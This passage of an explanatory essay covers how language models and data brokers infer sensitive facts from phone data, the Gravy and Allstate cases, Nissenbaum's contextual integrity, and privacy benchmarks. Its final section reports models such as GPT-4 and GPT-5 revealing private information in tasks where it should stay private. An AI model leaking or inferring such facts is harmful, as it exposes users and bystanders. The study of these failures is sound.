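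The app sent this data to two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.3 for text and location and Llama 3.2 Vision for photos. The researchers told the models to make inferences about sensitive subjects, including politics, relationships and medical conditions. Another step then chose the five inferences that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be accurate. The whole process took less than three minutes on average. Participants then rated how accurate each of their five inferences was and how comfortable they felt about it.

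Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate, 13.1% as somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate. They had no view on the rest. About a quarter of the inferences concerned location, and 17% concerned money. Another 8.5% concerned medical conditions, 4.5% religion and 2.6% mental health. About 2% contained an exact address.

Only the location is telemetry. People wrote the calendar entries, saved the contacts and took the photos or screenshots themselves. One participant's calendar had an entry celebrating two months on Concerta, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which is an easier clue than a heart rate sensor would ever provide. PRIVA-SEE reported that this person took Concerta, which the calendar already stated, and had ADHD, which was a small inference.

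The models mentioned location in their reasoning more often than any other kind of data. With only one position per phone, they often relied on what they knew about the neighbourhood. They inferred one person's membership in the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints from the many members in the area, and another's Hispanic or Latino descent from the area's large Hispanic population. Both participants confirmed the inference, but the models could have reached the same conclusion about anybody at those addresses. PRIVA-SEE therefore gives little idea of what months of movement data would add.

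### Mistakes, relatives and friends

When participants explained what was wrong, they most often cited income, which accounted for a third of the errors. The models tended to assume that people in wealthy neighbourhoods were wealthy. This assumption was especially likely to be wrong in this study, because 29% of participants earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8% of the US population.

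Another 19% of errors involved time, as when the model described an activity as current but the participant had stopped doing it. In 12%, the inference was about the wrong person. For example, PRIVA-SEE inferred from one participant's photos of somebody with a horse that the participant owned or rode horses, but the rider was the participant's daughter. Mistakes like these can still be useful to advertisers (a saddle company would probably want to reach a rider's parent), so Radway and colleagues call them "accurate-adjacent".

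Other errors were more basic. The models misread abbreviations, and the software that converted coordinates into street addresses sometimes gave them the wrong address.

PRIVA-SEE also drew many conclusions about people who had never installed it and had no chance to refuse. Nearly a quarter of the inferences were about "you or someone close to you", about 10% concerned family or other relationships, and 2% concerned children. It inferred a pregnancy from a calendar entry with a name and the word "ultrasound", and the participant said the pregnancy was a sister-in-law's. It also inferred from a contact at a paediatric genetics clinic that the participant, or someone close to them, had a child with a genetic condition.

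### Comfort with true and false inferences

Radway and colleagues found that participants were comfortable with 66% of the inferences they rated accurate, but with only 27% of those they rated extremely inaccurate. The overall relationship between rated accuracy and comfort was weak, with a correlation of 0.26 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

This doesn't show that people like being profiled accurately, because many of the accurate inferences were about things participants had already made public, such as the industry they worked in. In 65% of the cases where an accurate inference made participants uncomfortable, they said it was because the subject was private. One participant objected to an inference about a connection to addiction recovery because it could expose other people in recovery.

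Participants reacted to mistakes in different ways. One who described themselves as "so broke" worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might act on an inference that they were well off. Another was pleased to be mistaken for someone with a high income.

Seeing the inferences also made participants less comfortable letting a social media app access any of the four types of data, especially photos. About half said they would handle permissions differently, though the study didn't check whether they did. They had just spent half an hour on a privacy study, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Thirteen said they would be more comfortable sharing data than before.

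### What the 48.8% measures

A statement is more likely to be true if it covers more people. Suppose 5% of the population has some illness, and each participant has ten close relatives and friends. If cases were independent, the model could claim that "you or someone close to you" has the illness and be right for 43% of participants, without using any phone data. PRIVA-SEE also described one person as a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income, probably with dependants, which is true of many Americans.

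Radway and colleagues did not measure how often such claims would have been right by chance. They could have shown some participants inferences from a stranger's phone and asked them to rate those too. PRIVA-SEE's real advantage would have been about 19 percentage points if people had rated 30% of the stranger's inferences as accurate, and about 44 points if they had rated only 5% as accurate. Some inferences hardly need this check. For example, PRIVA-SEE found one participant's car insurance policy number, which nobody could guess, although it only had to read the number from a photo of the insurance card.

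Participants were also the only people who judged whether the inferences were correct. This is reasonable for many inferences, because people know their own jobs and families well. But they may deny an embarrassing fact or accept a flattering one, and they can't confirm an illness that no doctor has diagnosed. The SensorPersona study relied on its participants in the same way.

The way PRIVA-SEE selected its inferences makes the 48.8% figure even harder to interpret. Showing only the five most promising inferences should have raised the accuracy, and so should choosing revealing photos. But the system also favoured sensitive and specific claims, which are harder to get right than bland ones, and the ratings don't show which effect was larger. Either way, 48.8% is the accuracy of a small set of claims the system selected, not the chance that it could correctly answer a particular question,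 such as whether someone is pregnant.

This is also why the paper's comparison with data brokers is misleading. Radway and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, in which brokers correctly identified people's sex and age band 24.4% of the time on average. The brokers had to supply the same attributes for everyone, whereas PRIVA-SEE could include a person's religion if it was obvious and omit their age if it was not. A fair comparison would test the brokers and PRIVA-SEE on the sex and age band of the same people.

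Radway and colleagues describe their accuracy figures as a lower bound, because a large technology company has better models and far more data and computing power. That is a good argument about what such a company could infer if it tried, but it is less convincing for an ordinary app, since few apps get access to someone's calendar, contacts, photos and location all at once.

### Older models and newer ones

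None of these tests used a model released in 2026. GPT-4, which had the best results on Reddit posts, dates from 2023, PRIVA-SEE's models from 2024, and the newest models in the video and advertising studies from 2025. Today's models would probably do better on some of these tasks, but the existing results suggest the improvement would be uneven.

Larger models were much more accurate on Reddit posts. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 was right 51% of the time, the largest 66% and GPT-4 85.5%. Posts contain many clues such as the hook turn, and a model with more knowledge of the world can use more of them.

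With advertisements, by contrast, the newer GPT-5 was much more accurate than Gemini 2.0 Flash only at inferring sex. On the 100 sessions that people also judged, GPT-5 was right about sex 76% of the time and Gemini 60%. GPT-5 was hardly better on the other attributes and slightly worse on party preference, although with so few sessions, differences of a few points could be chance. A more capable model can't do better if a handful of advertisements contains almost no information about someone's politics.

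Telemetry probably includes both kinds of case. Regular stops beside a dialysis clinic are like the hook turn, because a model with knowledge of how clinics work can infer more from them. High cholesterol is more like party preference, since even SensorFM's sensor data predicted it no better than basic facts such as age and weight.

Researchers have started to test 2026 language models on sensor data. For example, WearableQA (Lee et al.) tested GPT-5.4. But its questions were about patterns in the records, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still be wrong about whether the wearer was depressed or unemployed.

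A language model can also use another model's predictions to make that judgement. Even a language model as bad at reading a week of raw sensor logs as GPT-4 was in 2024 could use predictions from SensorFM, which was good at telling who had a job.

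## How true and false inferences harm people

An inference usually harms someone only when a person or company acts on it. Suppose software labels every phone that spends its mornings beside a dialysis clinic "kidney failure". An employer who sees this label might deny a patient a promotion because of a true inference. The same label would be false for a nurse who works there, but a life insurer might still charge her for an illness she doesn't have. Someone could also use a driver's phone to find a passenger who never agreed to share anything.

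### What Gravy Analytics sold and lost

Gravy Analytics, a Virginia company, bought phone location data from other suppliers and had no contact with the phones' owners. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, described the business in a 2024 complaint, *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc., and Venntel, Inc.* Gravy claimed to process over 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices. Each signal came with the phone's advertising ID, a code that companies use to recognise the phone across apps and target advertisements to it.

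Some of this data comes from auctions for advertising space in apps. Another broker, Mobilewalla, bid in these auctions and kept the advertising ID, time and precise location in the bid requests, according to the Federal Register (2024). Other data comes from apps that ask for location for another reason. One of Gravy's suppliers used a consent screen that began "Let's get you some cash" and offered deals in nearby shops.

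Gravy's employees traced the walls of buildings on a map so that software could list the phones inside. The company then sorted phones into more than 1,100 groups for advertisers, including "Early Risers", "Women's Health" and "Likely Republican Voter". It claimed to have put over 250 million phones in at least one group. Customers could also order custom groups. For one customer, Gravy listed the phones at breast cancer events, and for another it listed people who attended particular churches, with the dates of their visits.

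Gravy settled, so no court has tested these allegations. In January 2025, the FTC (2025) approved a final order under which Gravy may no longer sell, share or use data about visits to sensitive places, apart from narrow exceptions for police and national security work.

That same month, a hacker published a sample of Gravy's data. Gravy's parent company, Unacast, told Norwegian regulators that someone had used a misappropriated key to get into its cloud storage. The sample contained more than 30 million location points, some of them at the White House and on military bases. An order against selling data doesn't recover stolen copies, and whoever holds them can draw new inferences years later.

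### Exposure to an employer or a partner

According to the FTC, a Catholic priest was forced to resign after a group correctly inferred his sexual orientation from phone location data and exposed it. The group bought the data, tracked priests' movements with it and identified him by name as having visited places associated with LGBTQ+ people. The FTC cites the case to show what such data makes possible, and does not allege that Gravy supplied it. Another priest who went to the same places to see a parishioner would have left a similar record, and might have struggled to keep his job after a false inference, even if he explained his visits.

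Cases of employers themselves buying inferences about staff or applicants are harder to find, partly because rejected applicants rarely learn what the employer knew.

A partner often needs little data, because they already know the person's name, friends and habits. In 2023 the New York Times reported on a woman in Louisiana who had left her husband and found that he could still track her Mercedes through the manufacturer's connected service. According to the FTC, someone could use Gravy's data to trace people to places such as domestic abuse shelters.

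### Advertisements aimed at patients

Chris McQueen finished treatment for leukaemia a year and a half ago but still sees advertisements for juice cleanses, "natural" cancer treatments and Mexican clinics that promise recovery with little chemotherapy. The advertisements appeared on McQueen's phone during visits to the oncologist and monthly blood tests, according to *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (Scaturro and Zenda, 2026), a KFF Health News investigation. It describes brokers who combine phones' locations with other data to infer illnesses, then sell the results to companies with unproven treatments. McQueen finds this sickening and fears that some patients will risk their lives by trying such treatments instead of following their oncologists' advice.

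The investigation is better evidence that the trade exists than that it caused these advertisements. Someone with leukaemia has probably also searched for the disease online or visited a hospital's website, which could attract the same advertisers. The timing fits location tracking, but people also look at their phones a lot in waiting rooms, so they may see more advertisements there anyway.

The FTC describes two cases in which location led more directly to advertisements. In 2018 the Massachusetts attorney general took action against a broker that sent advertisements about abortion and its alternatives to a group called "abortion-minded women", people whose phones had been in or near the waiting rooms of reproductive health clinics. Another organisation reportedly used phone IDs collected around clinics to promote "abortion reversal", a procedure without scientific support, to women who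 had taken the first abortion pill. Its advertisements received 14.3 million views. Where the inference about abortion was right, these campaigns reached women at a vulnerable moment. They would also have reached women who had come for contraception or after a miscarriage, who could find the same advertisements painful because the inference was wrong.

Brokers also sell estimates about people's bodies and habits. The Markup's *Who’s buying your personal data* (2026) reports that consumers who asked a major broker for their files found entries about their weight, their drinking and how likely they were to have a mammogram. It names insurers and banks among the buyers. A clinic could use the mammogram estimate to decide whom to remind about screening, and an insurer could use it to predict claims.

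According to the KFF investigation reprinted in the Gilmer Mirror (2026), advertising trade groups say that targeted advertising saves people time, makes products easier to find and pays for free apps. A couple shopping for a pram may well benefit, but a leukaemia patient who is offered a juice cleanse probably doesn't.

### Driving scores and insurance

In January 2025 Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its data company, Arity, over driving data collected through phones. Arity allegedly paid app developers millions of dollars to include its code in their apps. According to WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025), Arity chose apps that already used location, such as Life360 and Fuel Rewards, to avoid alerting people to the tracking. The code allegedly captured data every 15 seconds or less, and the resulting database covered more than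 45 million Americans. Accardi reports in *Allstate Allegedly Sold Driver Data To Other Insurance Companies* that the data included location, speed, and readings from the accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer, which apps can read without asking permission.

Texas says Allstate used the data to justify higher premiums. If a score correctly shows that someone speeds and brakes hard, charging that driver more may let the insurer charge careful drivers less. Insurers defend the technology this way. But a driver who doesn't know the score exists can't improve it by driving more gently.

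Driving scores can also be wrong about who was driving. A federal class action against Allstate and Arity alleges that the code couldn't reliably identify the driver, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Narrows Privacy Case Over Driver Data Collection* (2026). If so, a bus passenger could pay more for insurance because of how the bus driver braked. Even a score based on the right person's driving can seem unfair. Benavidez, writing for a Texas law firm, points out that night shifts and long commutes may look risky to an insurer, although many people can't change them.

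No one has yet proved that any particular driver paid more because of Arity's data. Allstate says that people share their data only after clear notice and an explicit opt-in, according to KSL's *Allstate must face privacy lawsuit over cellphone tracking of drivers*. In March 2026 the judge in the class action allowed most of the claims to proceed, but agreed that the complaint did not give premiums from before and after the alleged misuse, as InsuranceNewsNet reports in *Allstate can’t delete class action over alleged secret app tracking*. A higher bill alone would be weak evidence, because Texas car insurance rates rose 23% in 2024, according to Insurify's *Allstate Faces Data Collection Lawsuit from Texas Attorney General*, and many drivers would have paid more even without a score.

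The Texas suit has been delayed by a dispute over whether the state's courts can hear it. In April 2025 a trial judge ruled that Texas could not sue Allstate's parent company or Arity in Texas courts, because both are based elsewhere (Bloomberg Law, *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow*). Benavidez still describes the case against Allstate as continuing, which may refer to the insurance subsidiaries that Texas also sued. The state appealed the ruling on Arity, and the appeals judges seemed divided at a hearing on 21 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026).

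The appeal still appears to be undecided, and Ken Paxton, the attorney general who brought the suit, is leaving office. Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues (2026) report in *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* that his elected successor, Nathan Johnson, intends to review all of Paxton's lawsuits. In the class action, Allstate and Arity answered the remaining claims in April 2026, but Keller Rohrback, a law firm for the plaintiffs, says the court has not set a trial date.

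### Surveillance and changed behaviour

Gravy's subsidiary Venntel sold location data to public-sector customers, including government contractors. Its tools could follow one device continuously or list every device that entered an area. Venntel told potential customers that it had tracked a "VIP Device" for 90 days and found where its user slept and worked, and which other US government buildings they visited. AdExchanger reported that Gravy also allegedly had a contract with Homeland Security to track people crossing the border with Mexico. Mobilewalla drew criticism in 2020 for collecting data on Black Lives Matter protesters.

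The FTC does not name anyone an agency stopped or arrested because of Venntel's data. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because investigators could use location data as a lead and then rely on other evidence in court. The suspect might never learn how the investigation began.

People may also change what they do because they believe someone could be watching. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013, views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20%, according to Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016). Most of these readers had no reason to think anyone had singled them out.

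Penney studied reading rather than device data, but protesters who leave their phones at home are responding to a similar fear. They give up maps, a camera and a way to call for help. This kind of harm can occur even if an inference is false or nobody makes one, so exaggerated claims about what phones reveal can cause it too.

### Bystanders

Several of Gravy's groups also revealed something about people other than the phone's owner. "Elder Care Interest" suggests an ageing parent, and "Parents of High School Students" implies a teenager. The phones at a breast cancer event may belong to patients' daughters, friends and nurses. An advertiser that treats every owner as a patient would be wrong about these people, but someone who knows a daughter's family may correctly infer that her mother is ill.

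Venntel advertised that location data could reveal a device user's "known associates". Software can find these people by looking for phones that are often in the same place as the user's, but it may not distinguish a friend from someone who works in the same building. If the user is under investigation, a colleague could come under suspicion for working in the same office.

Bystanders are also less able to correct mistakes. A driver who suspects a bad score has raised their premium can at least question the insurer, but a man whose illness appears only in his daughter's records has no reason to ask the broker about it, and his own file wouldn't show it.

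### Whether inaccurate profiles matter

Some people reply that much commercial profiling is too inaccurate to do serious harm, and they are partly right. The brokers in the study that Radway and colleagues cite identified people's sex and age band correctly only about a quarter of the time. Gravy could label people "Stay-at-Home Parents" because they had visited toy shops and children's events, so many grandparents and nannies would get the label too. A nanny who sees an advertisement for nappies as a result is barely harmed.

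How much errors matter depends on how people use the profiles. The hypothetical health model described earlier flagged 1,070 of 10,000 users, but only 80 of those flagged were ill. A seller of fake cures who advertised to everyone flagged would reach 80 of the 100 people with the illness. That would take about 13 advertisements per patient, compared with 100 if the seller advertised to all 10,000 users. The 990 false alarms would matter little to the seller and wouldn't protect the patients. If an insurer refused cover to the same 1,070 people, it would turn away 990 healthy people, and most of the harm would come from the errors.

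Average accuracy is even less relevant in the priest's case, because someone looking for a person to expose can ignore the traces they can't interpret and pursue the one they can. In the Allstate class action, by contrast, one complaint is that the software was inaccurate. Low accuracy is a good reason to doubt that brokers know everyone intimately, but an inaccurate profile can still harm someone whose insurer believes it.

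### Older analytics and language models

None of these injuries is known to have depended on a language model. Gravy used building outlines and lists of visits, and the Allstate suits concern scores based on driving data. PRIVA-SEE did use language models on people's own phones, but those people had agreed to take part in an experiment.

The evidence that cheaper inference increases harm is therefore indirect. Gravy labelled 250 million phones, which suggests that a company will draw a conclusion about almost everyone once doing so costs very little. But using language models would make that kind of work more expensive. Checking whether a phone entered a building costs next to nothing, while SensorPersona's processing cost up to a dollar for each day of a person's data. At that rate, covering 250 million phones could cost up to $250 million a day.

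Language models probably matter more when someone is interested in one person. Analysing 90 days of data, the period in Venntel's example, would cost at most $90 at SensorPersona's prices. A simple rule can find where the person sleeps, but other inferences require knowledge that a jealous acquaintance may lack. In AdExchanger's example, a phone stops at a cardiologist's office, then a pharmacy, then a specialty infusion centre, which suggests a heart condition. Someone who found that trace among Gravy's stolen records might not see how the three addresses are connected, but could use a language model to find out.

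## Judging inferences by the norms of the setting: contextual integrity

Many of these harms arose because information that was acceptable in one setting reached another. An oncologist needs to know about a patient's leukaemia, but a company that sells juice cleanses does not. Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, built her theory of privacy, *contextual integrity*, on this difference. Under this theory, people keep their privacy as long as information about them flows according to the norms of the setting it came from.

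Nissenbaum (2004) developed the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with watching people in public. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) argues that one party recording ten of a shopper's trips is not equivalent to ten people each seeing the shopper's trolley on a different day. Older accounts of privacy had trouble with such cases. If privacy means secrecy, the shopper has none to lose, because anyone in the shop can see into the trolley.

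### The five parts of a flow

In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum describes any flow of personal information by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the condition under which it passes, which she calls the transmission principle. When a patient describes a symptom to a doctor, the patient is both sender and subject, and the condition is confidentiality. Other conditions include consent, sale, legal compulsion and reciprocity, where each side learns about the other. People on a street can see a passer-by who looks at them, but a street camera breaks this reciprocity because they can't see the person watching the screen.

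Senders, recipients and subjects are identified by their roles. Peter, for example, has duties as a doctor that he doesn't have as a private individual. Changing any of the five parts can make an acceptable flow unacceptable, so a statement such as "the app shares heart rate data" doesn't give enough detail to judge the flow.

Consent is only one of many possible conditions on a flow of information. Nissenbaum thinks some flows are fine without it and others are wrong even with it. Tax authorities, for example, can require people to report their earnings without violating their privacy. Phone permission prompts, however, are designed as if consent were nearly the whole of privacy.

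### Norms first, then purposes

To judge a new practice, one first compares it with the norms people already follow. These include laws, professional rules, and customs such as not asking colleagues what they earn. A practice that departs from them is a prima facie violation, meaning it is presumed wrong until someone justifies it.

The justification has to cover who gains and who loses, the effect on values such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes of the setting. This last part is the most distinctive. An ordinary argument about medical records weighs patients' embarrassment against, say, an employer's wish to hire healthy people. Nissenbaum adds that patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine and can endanger other people. The same reasoning sometimes justifies breaching a patient's confidentiality. Doctors must report certain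 infectious diseases to health officials, and Nissenbaum accepts this because it serves the aims of healthcare.

Nissenbaum acknowledges that the theory is conservative because it starts from existing norms. Some norms may have survived only because they suit powerful people. She hopes that examining interests and purposes will expose such cases, but people disagree about purposes too, such as whether doctors should steer patients or respect whatever they choose. The theory is therefore more useful for showing what has changed about an information flow than for settling whether the change is worth it.

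### Three recipients of the same inference

Suppose a patient spends three mornings a week at a dialysis clinic, and an assistant correctly infers from their phone's location that they have kidney failure. The inference could reach the patient, the assistant's developer or an advertiser.

| | To the patient | To the developer | To an advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant | The assistant | A data broker |
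| Subject | The patient | The patient | The patient |
| Type of information | Kidney failure | Kidney failure | Kidney failure |
| Condition | The patient asked for help that depends on it | Terms of service | Sale |
| Closest existing norm | People may know their own diagnosis | None that is settled | Medical facts stay with those who provide care |

If the patient asks for help planning a holiday, the assistant might suggest towns where visitors can get dialysis. This breaks no norm and supports the patient's treatment. But if it reads the suggestion aloud in an office, the patient's colleagues become recipients too. And if the phone belongs to the driver who brings the patient to the clinic, and the assistant works this out and mentions it, it has told the driver about the patient's illness.

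The developer's case is harder, because no old norm clearly covers it. One could compare the developer to a telephone company, which carries medical calls but shouldn't listen to them, or to a doctor's secretary, who needs the diagnosis to book the right appointment. The choice of comparison almost decides the answer, so the judgment has to rest more on the purposes. Using the inference to plan the holiday serves the patient. Adding it to a persona that the developer consults for every later request is harder to defend. Patients who found out might start leaving their phones at home on dialysis days and be unable to call for help if they felt faint on the way back.

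In the advertiser's case, both the recipient and the condition on which the information is shared conflict with medical confidentiality. Some patients would benefit from hearing about home dialysis equipment, but a poster in the clinic's waiting room would provide much of that benefit without telling the advertiser who is ill. Nissenbaum similarly criticizes targeted advertising in general. She argues that it serves advertising networks, arguably at the expense of the people profiled, and cites evidence that it discriminates by sex and race and makes people trust online shops less.

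### A conclusion that nobody sent

Listing the assistant as the sender in the table obscures a problem with how it obtained the information. The patient had agreed to share information of the type "location", and the assistant inferred "kidney failure" from it without anyone having sent it that information.

Nissenbaum illustrates the problem with a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party mentions that the first person whose confession he heard was a murderer. Another guest then says that he was the first person to confess to the priest. Anyone who heard both remarks knows that this guest is a murderer, although neither man said so.

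According to Nissenbaum, companies usually defend their inferences by assuming that the rules for the original data also cover whatever can be inferred from it. On this view, a firm that may hold your step count may also hold its estimate of whether you have heart disease. Many people have the opposite intuition, that if a shop can infer a pregnancy from vitamin purchases, it should treat the record of those purchases as carefully as information about a pregnancy.

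Nissenbaum adopts neither as a general rule. She treats the conclusion as its own type of information, and its arrival at a recipient as a new flow that needs its own justification. Suppose the norm is that Facebook may know users' sexual orientation only if they post it. Facebook then breaks the norm if it infers their orientation from their friendships, even if it obtained the list of friends legitimately. Whether the company should have an inference does not depend on whether the inference is statistically sound.

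This answer works well in the advertiser's case, because the advertiser receives a medical fact however the broker obtained it. It works less well when one company draws an inference and keeps it, because a flow normally needs two parties. Anupam Datta, who helped to express the theory in formal logic, has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth part, how the information is used, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. With this addition, using coordinates to plan a route and using them to diagnose an illness would be different practices, even if nothing leaves the developer's servers.

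Nissenbaum and several colleagues, including Datta, have also worked on adding the origin of information to contextual integrity, because the type of information may no longer be a reliable basis for protection. A rule based on origin could cover anything derived from location data, including conclusions nobody foresaw when the rule was written.

Another possibility is to restrict the original data more tightly once people learn what it can reveal. Americans, for example, once gave out their Social Security numbers freely, but calls to restrict them grew as their role in identity fraud became clear. Nissenbaum also compares harmless data to fertiliser, which US officials proposed to regulate more closely because people had made bombs from it. The comparison is limited because fertiliser has one notorious misuse, while a year of location data could support thousands of sensitive conclusions.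 Blocking them all would also block most of the data's ordinary uses.

Contextual integrity is even harder to apply to raw sensor readings, because people have firm views about who may know that they were at a hospital but none about who may know that a phone accelerated slightly at 7:04. Nissenbaum calls such readings data primitives. She describes a manufacturer of smart lighting and temperature controls for large buildings who insisted that privacy was irrelevant to the design because the sensors recorded only temperature, light and motion. But those readings can also show where people are in the building. The theory can't be used to judge the readings until someone interprets them, and by then the company may have held them for years.

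Nissenbaum thinks waiting for clear violations is untenable. She wants companies to open their methods of inference to inspection, and to have to show that the results do no harm, including to people they label wrongly. She argues that some companies have a good idea of what they can infer, since inferring it is their business. This argument is convincing for a broker that sells lists of pregnant women, but less so for the developer of a general language model, because the model can draw conclusions that nobody planned.

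### Surveys of what people accept

A company that wants to follow people's norms has to find out what they are. Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, showed that a survey can do this quickly and cheaply. They generated 3,840 scenarios in which smart-home devices send information to various recipients under various conditions, and had 1,731 American adults rate how acceptable the scenarios were. The survey took less than six hours and cost $2,800, or about 73 cents per scenario.

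A manufacturer could run such a survey before launching a thermostat. But the survey can cover only flows that somebody has thought to describe, which leaves out unexpected inferences. The wording also affects the answers. Nissenbaum cites research she did with Kirsten Martin in which people were more discerning about location sharing when they read about meaningful places, such as a hospital, than when they read about GPS coordinates. Respondents may therefore be more tolerant when asked about "location data" than when asked about "visits to a dialysis clinic".

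Monteiro and colleagues asked about inferences directly. They recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and used software to draw inferences from each person's chat history. Participants explored the results, then picked one inference from each of six categories, such as interests and relationships. From the remaining inferences in each category, the software added the one it rated most sensitive. One participant was missing an inference, which left 215 to rate.

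People were more curious than upset. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 on a scale of 1 to 5. One person compared the experience to reading a journal. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. Inferences they found intrusive but unsurprising had an average comfort rating of 3.17, compared with 1.74 for those that were both intrusive and surprising. These groups contained only 12 and 23 inferences, respectively, but in a statistical model of all 215, surprise was also associated with discomfort separately from intrusiveness. One woman didn't dispute the system's inference that she might be socially isolated, but she was startled that her chats had revealed it.

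As in the PRIVA-SEE study, inaccurate inferences were more likely to cause discomfort than accurate ones. People were uncomfortable with 22 of the 34 inferences they rated inaccurate, but with only 15 of the 166 they rated accurate. Those 15 included a legal record related to gender identity and details of unpublished research. Participants also rated 23 inferences as accurate but not useful for the system to have, and some of these were among the 15 that made them uncomfortable.

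The participants also rated how comfortable they would be if ChatGPT's developer used each inference to improve conversations, if advertisers used it to choose advertisements, and if outside tools used it to act for them.

| Average comfort, from 1 to 5 | Developer | Advertisers | Tools that act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inferences | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
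| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

Nissenbaum's theory would predict this pattern. The information stayed the same, but people's comfort fell by more than a point when the recipient and use changed. Even the nine participants with strong privacy concerns rated their comfort with the developer at 3.56 on average. Some reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the developer but not with advertisers. Because the questions changed the recipient and the use together, the ratings can't show which mattered more. The figures for outside tools are also uncertain, since about half the participants found the idea too abstract to distinguish from advertising.

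Participants also cared about why they had typed something. One had brainstormed ideas for a course called "acting for business", and the system recorded an interest in acting. Another had pasted in a job description, and the system recorded a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that users need separate controls over whether a system draws an inference, how long it keeps it and who else receives it. This usefully extends the theory, because someone might accept a holiday suggestion based on their dialysis but object if the assistant still stored the illness after a transplant.

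Eighteen people who know AI well are too few to establish a society's norms. They had also written the chats themselves, so they could usually trace an inference back to something they had said. Few people could do the same with a persona built from accelerometer readings and Wi-Fi names. If inferences feel creepy because they are surprising, those drawn from telemetry may well be less welcome than those drawn from chats.

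People are bad at predicting what a model can infer about someone, even from text they can read. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short synthetic posts, each of which allowed a language model to infer one attribute, such as age or occupation. Participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight attributes, and did only a little better than chance. The scoring was somewhat harsh, because it counted answers at the midpoint of the scale as wrong. But someone who thought a model could infer everything would have got only half marks.

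The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the post to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. Most participants paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy because a clue usually survives a change of wording. Replacing details with something more general or ambiguous worked better. ChatGPT did better than the participants, while Rescriber, a tool designed to remove personal details, did worse.

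These results weaken consent as a condition for inference. The developer would have to explain the likely inferences before asking for consent, or justify them some other way.

### How well language models apply the norms

An assistant that handles personal information has to make these judgements itself, often within seconds. ConfAIde, a 2023 test by Mireshghallah and colleagues, compares language models' behaviour in short scenarios with people's judgements. In situations where people would have kept information private, GPT-4 revealed it 39% of the time and ChatGPT revealed it 57% of the time.

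PrivacyLens, which Shao and colleagues published a year later, tests what models do as agents, for example when they write an email for a user. It draws its scenarios partly from US privacy rules for health, education and finance. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases and Meta's Llama 3 70B in 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did better when asked directly whether sharing the information was acceptable, so the ability to identify a norm evidently did not guarantee that a model would follow it during a task. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) describes later research on the same gap between judgement and behaviour, called Privacy in Action.

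Both tests are presented as applying contextual integrity, but some specialists dispute that they do. In *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) reviewed nine works on language models that use the theory, including ConfAIde and PrivacyLens. They found that all nine substituted laws or people's preferences for norms, and that none assessed whether the norms were justified. ConfAIde's scenarios also had only three parts: the type of information, the party collecting it and the use.

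The objection to using laws is that something legal, such as photographing a stranger on a train, may still invade a person's privacy. The objection to using preferences is that people might prefer to drop a rule that protects them. Many patients might prefer that doctors never report infectious diseases, but reporting protects everyone, including those patients. Shvartzshnaider also co-wrote the smart-home survey, which described its ratings as privacy norms. In his later paper, he and Duddu call for more caution about the method he helped to develop, and regard such surveys as a starting point.

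Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's critique matters most for tests that count leaks. A model that never revealed anything would get a perfect score, even if it refused to tell a new kidney specialist about a patient's dialysis. Under Nissenbaum's theory, that silence would be a failure to help, because the specialist should know. But an assistant can't consult doctors and ethicists before sending an email, so it will need some substitute for norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that the earlier work is still useful and mainly want researchers to be more careful about what they claim.

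They also question whether the tests are reliable, because a model's judgment of the same information flow can change when someone rephrases the question or reorders the answers. None of the nine works checked for both problems, so a single score may partly measure the wording of the test.

CIMemories, a newer test by Mireshghallah and colleagues, doesn't reward models for withholding everything, because each stored fact is necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others. Each invented user has more than 100 attributes. GPT-5 wrongly revealed 0.1% of the attributes in a single task, 9.6% over 40 tasks, and 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. It revealed different attributes on different runs. Telling models to be careful didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

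GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and today's models may well do better. But for an assistant that someone uses every day, the cumulative figures matter more than the 0.1%, because a recipient can't unlearn a diagnosis even if the assistant reveals it only once. Monteiro and colleagues cite evidence that models judge flows more accurately when they reason explicitly through the parts of contextual integrity, and their own software did this to decide which inferences were most sensitive. However, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) report in *Privacy Collapse* that even benign fine-tuning can break a model's ability to judge privacy in context.

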